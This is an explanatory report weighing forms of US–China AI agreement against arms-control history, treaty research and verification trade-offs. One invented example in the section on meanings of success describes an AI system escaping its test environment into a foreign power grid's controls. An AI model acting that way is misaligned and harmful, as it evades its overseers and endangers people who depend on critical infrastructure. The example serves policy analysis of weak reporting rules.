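# Which kinds of international AI agreement the historical record favours

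## What an international AI agreement can do and how to judge success

An international AI agreement is a commitment between governments about how they, or the companies they regulate, build, test, sell or use artificial intelligence. Most proposals concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time and the work of building them. Companies in the United States and China do most of that work, so the most important agreements would be between rivals. The dangers that governments cite include cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, armies that hand decisions to machines, and systems that improve themselves faster than people can supervise them. A government can regulate its own companies to reduce these dangers, but it cannot regulate its rival's companies, and it will hesitate to slow its own if the rival might not follow.

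A government that wants an agreement can't ask for everything at once, so it has to decide which one to seek first. The odds of success are poor. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study of past arms control by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes restraint by agreement as the exception, with states usually competing in military technology without it.

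Researchers disagree about how much older agreements can teach us about AI. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and set out the usual objections to the comparison. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the whole economy. AI is also digital and hard to detect, private companies build much of it, and people disagree about how dangerous it is. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that the comparison can still be useful, because we learn something by finding out that a nuclear policy would fail for AI, and why. This is a fair reason to study nuclear history, but it gives less support to copying a nuclear institution outright, which requires the two cases to be alike in whatever made the original work.

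### The forms on offer

Eight forms of agreement recur in proposals for AI. The table lists them roughly in order of how much a state has to give up.

| Form | What it is | What a state must do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence-building measure | A step that lowers the risk of misreading another state without limiting what it may own or build | Talk | The 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow |
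| Notification agreement | A commitment to tell other states promptly about specified accidents or activities | Disclose | The 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which followed the Chernobyl disaster by five months |
| Joint research | A common programme in which scientists from several states work and share results | Coordinate | CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva |
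| Technical standard | An agreed specification for building, testing or running something | Coordinate | The standard sizes of shipping containers |
| Supplier group | States that export a sensitive technology and coordinate their export rules, usually without a treaty | Coordinate | The Nuclear Suppliers Group |
| Cap | A numerical limit on an activity or stock that remains allowed below it | Refrain, above a number | The limits on battleship tonnage in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 |
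| Prohibition | A rule that forbids an activity or type of system outright | Refrain | The 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently |
| Inspection agency | An international body whose staff may enter sites or examine records to check compliance | Admit inspectors | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) |

The order is only rough. A narrow prohibition can require very little from states. The ban on blinding lasers still allows armies to use "dazzlers", which blind people temporarily, and CNAS gives this as one reason the ban has held. Joint research can require a lot from them. Ding's study of American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, included in Hatz's review, found that sharing the more complex safety technologies took a high degree of trust because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

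Supplier groups differ from the other seven forms of agreement because the state they burden most is usually a buyer outside the group. A government can form one without its rival's consent, and probably against its rival's wishes. The other seven forms need the rival's participation if the aim is to change what the rival does.

An inspection agency usually exists to check some other promise, as the IAEA checks the promise of most states not to build nuclear weapons. This checking, called verification, doesn't always require inspectors. CNAS argues that a formal verification system may be necessary where a state can build a weapon in secret; elsewhere, governments have relied on their own intelligence services. Much of the reluctance to accept verification arises because the openness that would reassure a rival can also show it where to attack.

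### Binding and non-binding commitments

Any of these forms can be binding or non-binding, except the inspection agency, which usually needs a treaty to give its staff a right of entry. A binding agreement creates obligations under international law. If a state breaks one, the states it has wronged may demand reparation or, for a serious breach, stop meeting their own obligations. Binding agreements are usually treaties, which are slow to bring into force. In the United States, for example, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. A non-binding agreement is a political promise that leaders can make quickly and their successors can drop just as quickly.

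Binding and non-binding agreements differ less in practice than their names suggest, because no police force enforces either. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT II treaty on nuclear missiles and bombers in 1979. The United States never ratified it, but both governments said they would respect its limits, and Washington abandoned them only in 1986. By contrast, the United States lawfully left the binding Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Countries can also show restraint without any agreement. Germany withdrew a saw-backed bayonet during the First World War after reports that British and French troops were torturing and killing soldiers who carried it. CNAS concludes more generally that, in the heat of war, fear of reprisal restrains armies and international condemnation does not.

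A written text, binding or not, makes clear what the parties promised. In November 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* pointed out that no written statement from the talks contained that agreement ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) printed Bessent's account beside one from China's state news agency, which reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*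 asked whether a commander would have to approve each strike or just the operation as a whole. Nobody outside the room can tell, so it would be hard to show that either country had broken the promise, or to rely on it.

### Four meanings of success

People who say that an agreement "worked" can mean four things. The weakest is conclusion, which means that the states signed it. Next is compliance, which means that the parties do what the text requires. Changed behaviour is more demanding, because states must act differently from how they would have acted without the agreement. The fourth is reduced danger, which is the reason for making an agreement at all.

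A state that promises only what it already meant to do can comply fully without changing its behaviour. Political scientists use the term depth for how far an agreement makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Depth is hard to measure because nobody can observe what would have happened without the agreement, which is also why statistical findings about treaties need careful reading. An agreement can also change behaviour a great deal even if some parties cheat. CNAS, which counts arms control as successful only when it restrains what states actually do, puts the bans on chemical and biological weapons among the most successful agreements even though some states have violated them.

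An agreement can also change behaviour without reducing danger. The 1922 naval treaty stopped a race in battleships but set no limit on the total tonnage of cruisers, and the navies went on to compete in those. The change in behaviour may also be temporary. States that had agreed to limit submarine warfare and the bombing of cities showed some restraint early in a war, but abandoned it once fighting made the limits hard to keep.

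An invented case shows how little the weaker kinds of success can be worth. Two rival states, each home to leading AI companies, agree to tell each other within a day about any AI accident that kills more than a hundred people. Over the next four years no accident kills that many, so neither state has to report anything. In the third year, an AI system at one company gets out of its test environment and into the controls of a foreign power grid, where engineers shut it down after an hour. Nobody dies in this near miss, so the government has no duty to report it, and a company in the other state goes on running the same kind of test with the same flaw. The two states have concluded an agreement and complied with it fully, but it has not led any company to train, test or guard a model differently, and the danger has grown along with the models. A lower threshold for reporting might have helped,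 but the two governments would have found it much harder to agree on.

### Two answers to the question of where to begin

Many people who work on this would start small. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), a paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. CNAS thinks a ban on all military uses of AI is probably infeasible and that rules for specific uses are more promising. It recommends small steps now to prepare for larger ones.

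The argument for modest agreements rests partly on the failure of the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in 1946. The plan would have given an international body a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activity, and the Soviet Union rejected it. In Hatz's review, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that Moscow saw the plan as a way to lock in American dominance, and they expect rivals to view any AI proposal that freezes one country's lead in the same way. They add that the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and saw a shared interest in it. On this view, the United States and China need some common understanding of what stability in AI would mean before they can agree to limit anything, and they would reach it through modest agreements.

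The other support is momentum, since CNAS finds that successful agreements tend to build on earlier ones. The 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines probably made the 2008 ban on cluster munitions possible, and the Cold War treaties on strategic weapons probably made one another more likely. The two bans are weak evidence for AI because the United States, Russia and China have joined neither, so the momentum was among states that were already willing. The Cold War treaties are a much closer match because they bound two hostile powers. But a general easing of tension, rather than momentum, could have produced both the early treaties and the later ones.

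Critics of starting small reply that narrow accords are easy to reach because they change little. The same history offers them support. Many of the successes that CNAS records involve weapons that were not especially effective, and CNAS ranks military value as the most important influence on whether states want arms control at all. Frontier AI looks extremely valuable to both sides, so modest agreements might lead nowhere, or do some harm if leaders can cite them as proof that they have dealt with the problem.

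The critics' other argument is that time may be short. Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, told the prime minister in November 2026 that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them, though it called itself "highly uncertain". It also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. If the institute's worry is even roughly right, governments cannot count on having the eleven years that separated the ban on mines from the ban on cluster munitions. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US Congress, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and says that this cannot wait until 2027.

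There is also a historical argument for bold proposals. Zaidi and Dafoe, whose work Hatz also reviews, describe 1944 to 1951 as a brief period in which governments seriously considered proposals that would normally have looked naive. A government that uses such a period to negotiate only a hotline may not get another chance at a more ambitious agreement. But the bold proposals of those years failed too, and urgency alone did not persuade the Soviet Union.

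Much of the dispute depends on how long the dangerous systems will take to arrive. If they are decades away, an agreement that does little by itself can still be worth having for what it leads to. If they are only a few years away, the first agreement should be judged by how much it changes, and a government has to seek the deepest commitments its rival will accept.

### AI diplomacy in December 2026

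The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have so far agreed to little more than talks. In September they announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, but it was unclear which incidents would qualify, according to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI followed in November, days after Washington had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year in Miami in mid-December, at the summit of the G20, a group of large economies. Trump has declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and Stan (2026), in *The US will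 ask the G20 not to build anything*, reported in September that his officials planned to press the other members not to create new AI oversight bodies. Andy Burnham, the prime minister of Britain, which holds the G20 presidency in 2027, is seeking a "Manchester Compact" under which people could tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in, developers would report incidents quickly, and independent experts would check how they manage risk. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* also promises details of new international standards before the Miami summit. Hardly anyone knows yet what legal form the compact would take, and London is likely to avoid any substantial move in Miami and open private talks instead, according to a Politico report that Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* relayed in Greek.

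## Checking which conditions for success are present

Before choosing one of the eight forms, a government can check which conditions for success are present for AI. These are features of a technology or its politics that successful past agreements tended to share. Researchers have looked for them by studying past cases, modelling how rivals bargain, and pooling statistical studies of treaties. Each method has different weaknesses, so a condition deserves more trust if more than one method supports it.

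### Lessons from 44 attempts at arms control

The longest list of cases is in a CNAS study by Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth, which covers 44 attempts to restrain weapons, from ancient Hindu rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. They judged about two dozen of these successful, some with exceptions. Six failed outright, including the medieval popes' ban on the crossbow and the 1907 ban on bombing undefended cities. Most of the others lasted for a time or had mixed results, and the outcomes of three ancient rules are unknown.

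This is a surprisingly good record for something the same study calls exceptional, but the list mostly leaves out weapons that states never tried to limit. It also includes several things that few armies wanted, such as nuclear weapons on the seabed, weapons on the moon, and bullets whose fragments don't show up on X-rays. Some of the verdicts are also generous. The ban on cluster munitions counts as generally successful, although Syria, Saudi Arabia and Russia, which never joined it, have kept using them.

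CNAS explains the outcomes with two groups of criteria, which build on earlier lists by the legal scholars Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof. Desirability is how much states want to control a weapon, which depends on its military value weighed against its "horribleness", meaning the suffering or instability it causes. Feasibility is whether control could work if states wanted it, which depends on whether they can set a clear limit, keep to it, check each other's compliance, and bring in enough countries.

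When states decide whether to give up a weapon, its military value usually matters more than the suffering it causes. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than chemical weapons, yet most states have given up chemical weapons while the nuclear powers have kept their nuclear weapons, because nuclear weapons have so much more military value to them.

Clear rules help because each side can tell what the other has promised. Complete bans have held up better in war than rules that allow a weapon in some places and forbid it in others. A 1980 protocol allowed landmines as long as armies kept them away from civilians, and by the mid-1990s there were more than 110 million mines in 68 countries. Even complete bans have complications in their definitions. The cluster munitions treaty forbids the weapon under any circumstances but defines it so that Australia could keep an artillery shell that releases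 two smaller anti-tank munitions.

A clear line can still fail if a state crosses it by accident. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) gives the example of the Second World War, when Germany and Britain both held back at first from bombing cities. In August 1940 German bombers strayed off course and hit central London, Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Hitler responded with the Blitz. The paper also cites James Morrow's study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, which found that a violation of the laws of war by one side almost always led to violations by the other. This supports the point that armies hold back mainly for fear of reprisal.

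The number of countries an agreement needs to include matters most when it changes. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union could settle limits on missile defences and medium-range missiles between themselves. Both treaties later ended because missiles in countries outside them had become a concern. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty because of North Korean and Iranian missiles, and Russia complained that the treaty on medium-range missiles did not bind China.

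Case studies like these are limited because their criteria come from the same cases they explain. Scharre and Lamberth decided both what counted as success and why it happened, and others might read the same history differently. Researchers using other methods have arrived at some of the same conditions, which gives those conditions some support.

### Why states refuse inspectors

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals seldom agree to limit their arms. Military spending takes about 2.2% of the world's output, and two rivals would both be richer if they skipped an arms race and agreed to the balance of power it would have produced. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman think this can't be the whole explanation, because a state that wants to prove its honesty can let in foreign inspectors.

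CNAS describes how an inspector who confirms that a base holds no forbidden missiles also learns how to attack it. An agreement therefore has to be transparent enough to reveal cheating and secure enough that the inspecting side can't exploit what it learns, and sometimes no level of inspection meets both requirements.

They set this out in a model with one state that might arm and another that watches it. In each period the first state can pay a cost *k* for a chance *λ* of acquiring new weapons. If it succeeds, everyone knows. If it fails, the watching state notices the attempt with probability *τ*. A deal spares both sides the cost of an arms race or a war, and *S* is the value of that saving, out of which the watching state can reward the other for its restraint. *G* is what the first state would gain from having the weapons, compared with what it would get once the deal had collapsed.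 Leaving out the discounting of future gains, a deal without inspectors can hold only if:

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λ* × *G* − *k*

The left side is the reward a cheat would lose, multiplied by the chance of losing it, and the right side is what the cheat can expect to gain.

For illustration, suppose *λ* is 0.1, *k* is 1, *G* is 50 and *S* is 10. The expected gain from cheating is then 4. If the rival's spies would notice one failed attempt in five, the expected loss is only 2.8, so cheating is worthwhile and there is no deal. If inspectors would notice half of the failed attempts, the expected loss rises to 5.5, which is enough to deter cheating. But if the inspectors also learn where the country's defences are weak, the inspecting state could do better for itself in a war or an arms race, and will demand at least as much from the deal. If this uses up 4 of the 10 units of saving,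 the remaining 6 give an expected loss of 3.3, and the deal fails again.

Coe and Vaynman then looked for this trade-off in three arms races that together account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. They argue that Iraq obstructed inspectors after the Gulf War because it expected the United States to use the inspectors' findings to overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had forbidden weapons to hide. Between the world wars, France would accept limits on conventional arms only with inspections, but Britain refused inspections that might reveal its weaknesses. The great powers did limit battleships, which spies could count. Most Cold War agreements covered weapons that each superpower could monitor on its own.

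The three cases show that the trade-off was a serious obstacle in arms races that make up a large part of modern military history. They can't show that it was the main obstacle everywhere, since hostile governments have many reasons to refuse an agreement. They also suggest a practical test, which is whether a rival could check a particular promise from outside.

### Telling military uses from civilian ones

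This trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Political scientists have sorted 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves by how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones, and by how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. The second feature matters because inspectors of a technology used everywhere will learn about much more than the agreement covers.

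Long-range missiles show how much the first feature matters. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on them and asked to inspect missile sites and space-launch sites, because the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch facilities for missiles and space launches. The Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s military missiles sat in hardened underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from a few well-known sites. American intelligence agencies could tell them apart, so the United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

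Agreements on weapons in space became harder to reach as satellites developed. The superpowers banned nuclear weapons in orbit, without any special provision for checking, when few satellites existed and each had a narrow purpose. Later spacecraft could manoeuvre up to a satellite to repair or destroy it, and armies and businesses had come to depend on satellites for many purposes. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a complete ban, and that inspections might disclose too much.

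Nuclear technology is an intermediate case. A plant that makes fuel for a power station can also make material for a bomb, so only inspectors can tell what it is making. But nuclear plants are separate from the rest of a country's industry and armed forces, so an inspector there learns little about anything else. This helps explain why so many countries have accepted IAEA inspections.

AI looks like a bad case on both counts, because military and civilian systems can run on the same kind of software and governments expect to use AI in almost everything. Of the five other technologies in this position (cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and later space technology), only biotechnology has produced an arms control treaty, which has no inspectors. The researchers who grouped these technologies expect controls on military AI to fail for the same reason, and suggest that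 states regulate how others use AI instead of what they possess. The drawback is that nobody can respond until the harm has happened.

The forecast may not cover every AI agreement. The researchers left enabling technologies, such as microprocessors and communications, off their list, and AI has at least as much in common with these as with a tank. A technology can also change position, as missiles did. More importantly, an agreement does not always have to separate military from civilian uses. CNAS points out that several Cold War treaties limited whole classes of missile, whether or not they carried nuclear warheads, because a rival could count missiles more easily than it could look inside them. Similarly, a limit on all very large training runs (the long computations that produce frontier models) would apply whatever the model was for, so nobody would have to guess at its purpose. But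 it would burden civilian companies more, and inspectors could still pick up trade secrets.

### What treaties achieve on average

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) is the most ambitious attempt to measure whether treaties work. The project's leader told Democracy Without Borders, which campaigns for global democracy, that the team spent ten years on it, searching 11 databases and going through 24,096 records to find 224 quantitative evaluations of treaties. The team then pooled the results of the 82 better studies in a meta-analysis to produce overall estimates.

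Only treaties on trade and finance consistently did what their drafters intended, while those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security mostly did not. Hoffman and colleagues identify enforcement mechanisms as the one design choice that could make treaties in these other fields more effective. Poirier and Hoffman also recommend them to policymakers in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*.

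This seems to conflict with the fact that states obey most treaties. A group of scholars including Abram Chayes, Antonia Chayes and Oran Young had concluded from this high compliance that enforcement hardly matters. They argued that states usually break a treaty because they misunderstood it, lacked the means to carry it out, or faced social or economic changes they couldn't control. They therefore favoured talking to these states, helping them comply and clarifying the treaty, since punishment would be costly and damage relations.

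Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is high but dispute what others conclude from it. They compare states to a school orchestra choosing its music. An orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals may make as few mistakes as before because it has switched to easier pieces. States also choose what to sign, and they rarely spend years negotiating promises they expect each other to break. If most treaties require little, states will comply with most treaties, and we can learn nothing from the compliance rate about how they would treat a demanding one.

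Downs and colleagues use tariffs to illustrate why deeper agreements need stronger punishments. In their example, two countries would each charge 100% tariffs without a treaty. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5%, because neither side gains much by cheating. Deeper cuts bring larger benefits, but the temptation to cheat grows faster, and even the threat of permanent retaliation can't support a cut of more than about 37%. These figures depend on the assumptions of the example. If a breach takes years to discover, as it might with AI, the cheat keeps its gains for longer and the punishment has to be harsher still.

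Together these two studies are the best evidence against soft accords on AI. A declaration of principles or a promise to talk usually lacks an enforcement mechanism, the feature Hoffman and colleagues think could help. If both governments keep to such an accord, Downs and colleagues would say they probably chose it because it was easy to keep.

A defender can reply that some agreements don't need enforcement. If a hotline reduces the risk of accidental war, neither government gains by ignoring a call. Downs and colleagues see nothing wrong with shallow agreements in themselves, but they object to people expecting demanding agreements to work the same way.

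Hoffman and colleagues' findings are also open to objection. States may put enforcement into the treaties they already mean to keep, in which case enforcement is credited with results that came from their intentions. An average over many treaties can hide a few that worked, and statistical evaluation suits a treaty with a hundred members better than a bargain between two rivals. *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access* reports that Hoffman and colleagues suggest the successful treaties changed states more through shared norms and habits than through long legal processes. Regular meetings between officials could plausibly build some of those norms and habits without a binding text.

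These replies are enough to defend a hotline, but they give much less support to the claim that soft accords will lead to limits on frontier AI, because nothing in either study suggests that shallow agreements deepen by themselves. The main support for that claim is still the momentum between successive treaties that CNAS describes.

### Seven conditions, and how AI does on each

This research points to about seven conditions for success. The evidence is strongest for visible compliance, which both the historical cases and the bargaining model support. Morrow's wars, the tariff example and the pooled evaluations all support the need for a way to punish breaches. The evidence is weakest for an existing institution, and rests mostly on the observation that successful agreements often follow earlier ones. The scores below rate each condition for frontier AI as 0 (absent), 1 (partly present)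 or 2 (present). These illustrative scores are rough judgements about the position in December 2026, and a reader who knows the subject could reasonably change several of them.

The first condition is a shared interest, because without one there is nothing to negotiate. A narrow one can be enough, since the United States and the Soviet Union opposed each other nearly everywhere and still limited their missiles. *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (Trachtenberg 2025), published by the American think tank the National Institute for Public Policy, argues that meaningful arms control is impossible because the United States wants stability while its adversaries want to upset it. The Soviet case is evidence against that argument. Trump and Xi have both spoken of keeping AI under human control, but neither has said which advantage he would give up for it. The score for this condition is 1.

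AI currently scores 2 on having few necessary parties, its highest score on any condition, because an agreement between the United States and China could cover most frontier work. CNAS warned in 2022 that more efficient computing might spread advanced AI more widely, which would lower this score over time.

A clear line is possible for AI, but the two governments haven't drawn one. Any soldier could understand "no gas", but "no AI" would be about as workable as a ban on industrial technology would have been in the nineteenth century. A usable line must cover a particular application or something measurable. The Shenzhen understanding covers a particular application, but it is too vague to hold anyone to. The score is 1.

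AI does worst, scoring 0, on whether others can see compliance without learning secrets. A missile with AI in it can look identical to one without, and a government could change the software after inspectors left. Chips and data centres are easier to observe than software, and CNAS suggests restricting hardware as one way around the problem, but no agreement between the two countries does this yet.

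The cost of restraint is high because both governments expect AI to bring wealth and military power. Washington's latest chip restrictions on China suggest that it thinks a lot is at stake. The score for low cost is 0.

Each side could punish a breach by no longer keeping its own promises, and the United States could also cut off more chips. But the United States already restricts chips for its own reasons, and a penalty that China suffers whether or not it complies gives it no reason to comply. The threat would work better if the United States offered to relax the restrictions in return for compliance. This condition scores 1.

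The last condition is an existing institution that could run an agreement. The new dialogue and incident channel are a start, but Washington opposes new AI oversight bodies, so the score is 1.

### Scoring the forms

Each form of agreement needs only some of these conditions. A form is rated by the weakest condition it needs, because a clear line is little use if nobody can see who crosses it. The table lists the conditions each form needs, with today's scores in brackets, and the resulting rating. The last column shows the rating if compliance became visible, raising that score from 0 to 2.

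| Form | Conditions needed | Rating now | Rating if compliance becomes visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence-building measure | Shared interest (1) | 1 | 1 |
| Notification agreement | Shared interest (1), clear line (1), institution (1) | 1 | 1 |
| Joint research | Shared interest (1), institution (1) | 1 | 1 |
| Technical standard | Shared interest (1), clear line (1) | 1 | 1 |
| Supplier group | Few parties (2), clear line (1) | 1 | 1 |
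| Cap | Shared interest (1), few parties (2), clear line (1), visible compliance (0), punishment (1) | 0 | 1 |
| Prohibition | Shared interest (1), few parties (2), clear line (1), visible compliance (0), low cost (0), punishment (1) | 0 | 0 |
| Inspection agency | Shared interest (1), visible compliance (0), institution (1) | 0 | 1 |

Exporters can form a supplier group without the rival, so the rival doesn't need to share an interest. States can also agree to cap something they value highly, as the superpowers did with their nuclear missiles, which they valued above almost any other weapon. A prohibition does require that states lose little by restraining themselves, because they must give up everything it covers.

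At present, five forms of agreement score 1 and the three most demanding score 0. If engineers found a way for each government to confirm the size of the other's large training runs without learning how the models work, the cap and the inspection agency would both rise to 1, level with the hotline. The prohibition would stay at 0, because being able to check a ban doesn't reduce what a government gives up by obeying it. On these scores, research on verification would do more for caps than for bans.

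If a serious accident frightened both governments and raised shared interest to 2, with everything else as it is today, only the prospects for the confidence-building measure would improve. Notification and joint research would still lack an institution, which is a reason to set one up before a crisis. Compliance with a cap would still be impossible to check.

The ratings depend on which conditions are listed in the second column. If a notification agreement is listed as needing visible compliance, its rating falls from 1 to 0. There is a fair argument for listing that condition, because radiation from a nuclear accident can cross borders and reveal the accident, while an AI company's near miss might leave no trace abroad. The weakest-condition rule can also be too strict. It would have given 0 to the 1972 treaty on biological weapons, which has no inspectors but which CNAS counts as generally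 successful.

A single set of scores for frontier AI also hides large differences between possible agreements. Promising never to let AI launch nuclear weapons might require both sides to give up very little, so it would score 2 on cost, although each side would still struggle to check the other's command systems. The conditions affect one another. If scientists from both countries worked together on verification, the score for visible compliance might rise, while a supplier group aimed at China might lower the score for shared interest.

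The method's biggest omission is depth, or how much an agreement changes what states do. It rates how likely an agreement is to hold, so easy agreements will nearly always rate better, which is the pattern Downs and colleagues warned about. A notification agreement gets a 1 even if its threshold is so high that nobody ever has to report anything. A government should therefore set each rating beside an estimate of what the agreement would change. If it expects dangerous systems within a few years, it may do better to fund verification to make a cap possible than to collect agreements that already score 1.

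## How early arms control moved from hotlines to limits on weapons

People who would start with modest AI agreements often point to the nuclear diplomacy of the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union opened a hotline in 1963, froze their long-range missiles in 1972 and agreed to cut them in 1991. It is unclear whether the early agreements caused the later ones or had to come first, though the sequence can look as if each agreement made the next possible.

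| Year | Step | What it asked of the parties | Years since previous step | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | Baruch Plan | Put all dangerous nuclear activity under an international body | – | Soviet Union rejected it |
| 1959 | Antarctic Treaty | Keep military bases and nuclear explosions out of Antarctica, and admit each other's observers there | 13 | In force |
| 1963 | Hotline | Staff a direct line between Washington and Moscow | 4 | In use |
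| 1963 | Limited Test Ban Treaty | Stop nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | 0 | In force |
| 1967 | Outer Space Treaty | Put no nuclear weapons in orbit and no military bases on the moon | 4 | In force |
| 1968 | Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | Nuclear powers: don't help others get the bomb. Everyone else: never acquire it | 1 | In force |
| 1972 | SALT I and Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | Freeze long-range missile launchers for five years, and limit missile defences to two sites each | 4 | SALT I expired in 1977; the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 |
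| 1987 | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | Destroy all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, and admit inspectors | 15 | Ended in 2019 |
| 1991 | START I | Cut to 6,000 long-range warheads each, and admit inspectors | 4 | Expired in 2009 |

Two weaker agreements came during the 15-year gap after 1972. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons but took 16 years to enter into force, and the 1979 SALT II treaty never entered into force.

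### From the Baruch Plan to talks on testing

The Baruch Plan failed largely because the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about who would go first. The United States offered to give up its bombs once an international authority controlled the world's uranium and dangerous nuclear plants, and it wanted no UN Security Council veto over punishing violators. The Soviet Union wanted states to destroy the bombs before setting up the controls, and to keep its veto. A better draft might not have helped. In Asterisk magazine, Carl Robichaud quotes the Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko, who was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb and that Stalin knew Truman would keep his. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

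In the early 1950s the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged arms control proposals mainly to score propaganda points, according to *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40* (Kimball and Boese, 2003). A 1955 Soviet plan included a ban on nuclear tests but also required closing all foreign military bases, which the United States could not accept while it was defending West Germany. Public alarm about radioactive fallout from open-air tests then gave both governments a reason to negotiate seriously. In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing and began talks in Geneva.

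This moratorium relied on matching announcements, with no treaty or inspectors. It held for nearly three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a set of case studies from an American research organisation unrelated to CNAS, classes it as a success that ended in failure. After the collapse, Washington would not consider another informal halt to underground tests, according to an internal history by the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (1968). In 1962 the four nuclear powers set off 178 nuclear explosions, a record.

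### Why the 1963 test ban was partial

Both sides said they wanted to ban all nuclear tests. Underground tests were the obstacle, because from a distance the shaking from a small one can look like an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. In ADST's *Negotiating the Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2016), a collection of diplomats' memories, one of the Americans recalls that a suspicious "wiggle on the seismograph" would trigger a visit.

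The two governments argued for years over how many visits each would have to accept. The figures below come from Time's *Test Ban Chronology* and Kennedy's (1963) *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*. For April 1963, they come from a newspaper report, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, which relied on unnamed sources.

| Date | Yearly inspections the United States wanted | Yearly inspections the Soviet Union offered |
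|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | 0 |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| April 1963 | About 4 (30 over seven years) | 2 or 3, with hints of withdrawing the offer |
| July 1963 | None, for a partial ban | 0 |

The Soviet offer of December 1962 grew out of a misunderstanding. The Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, believed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had suggested two to four inspections, so he thought he was meeting the American position. Dean said the only figure he had mentioned was eight to ten. The two sides had talked informally and without an interpreter. Kennedy thought the Soviet Union had merely returned to a number it had mentioned before.

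The scale of each inspection was also a problem. The U.S. State Department's 1963 negotiating instructions, *Todis 806 to Geneva, February 18*, describe what one inspection would involve. The United States and Britain would choose the event. A team of 20, including 14 American or British technicians, could then search up to 500 square kilometres, about a third of the area of Greater London, for up to six weeks, partly from low-flying helicopters. An equal number of Soviet observers would go with them, and the Soviet Union could keep them out of a sensitive military building. Drilling could add three to six months. Seven such surveys might take 42 weeks of the year even without drilling.

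The Soviet Union's fear of espionage was reasonable, since it had shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory in 1960. In July 1963 Khrushchev compared American assurances to a cat's promise to eat only the mice in a room and leave the bacon. Agreeing on five inspections would not have removed the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe.

American officials wanted more than three visits because there were so many tremors they could not explain. If, for example, seismographs left 21 events a year unexplained and one was a secret test, inspectors who visited seven at random would have a one in three chance of visiting the test. If better instruments cut the unexplained events to nine, three visits would give the same chance. The 21 is invented, but by 1965 the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency thought that a new seismic network would leave only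 about nine larger events a year unidentified, and that three inspections would be as effective as seven would have been in 1963. By then, Khrushchev's offer of two or three was no longer available.

The American military chiefs disagreed with the agency, arguing that some useful tests would be too small to notice, so nobody would know where to send the inspectors. This is a good objection, and it applies to any inspection system that relies on outside signals to choose its targets.

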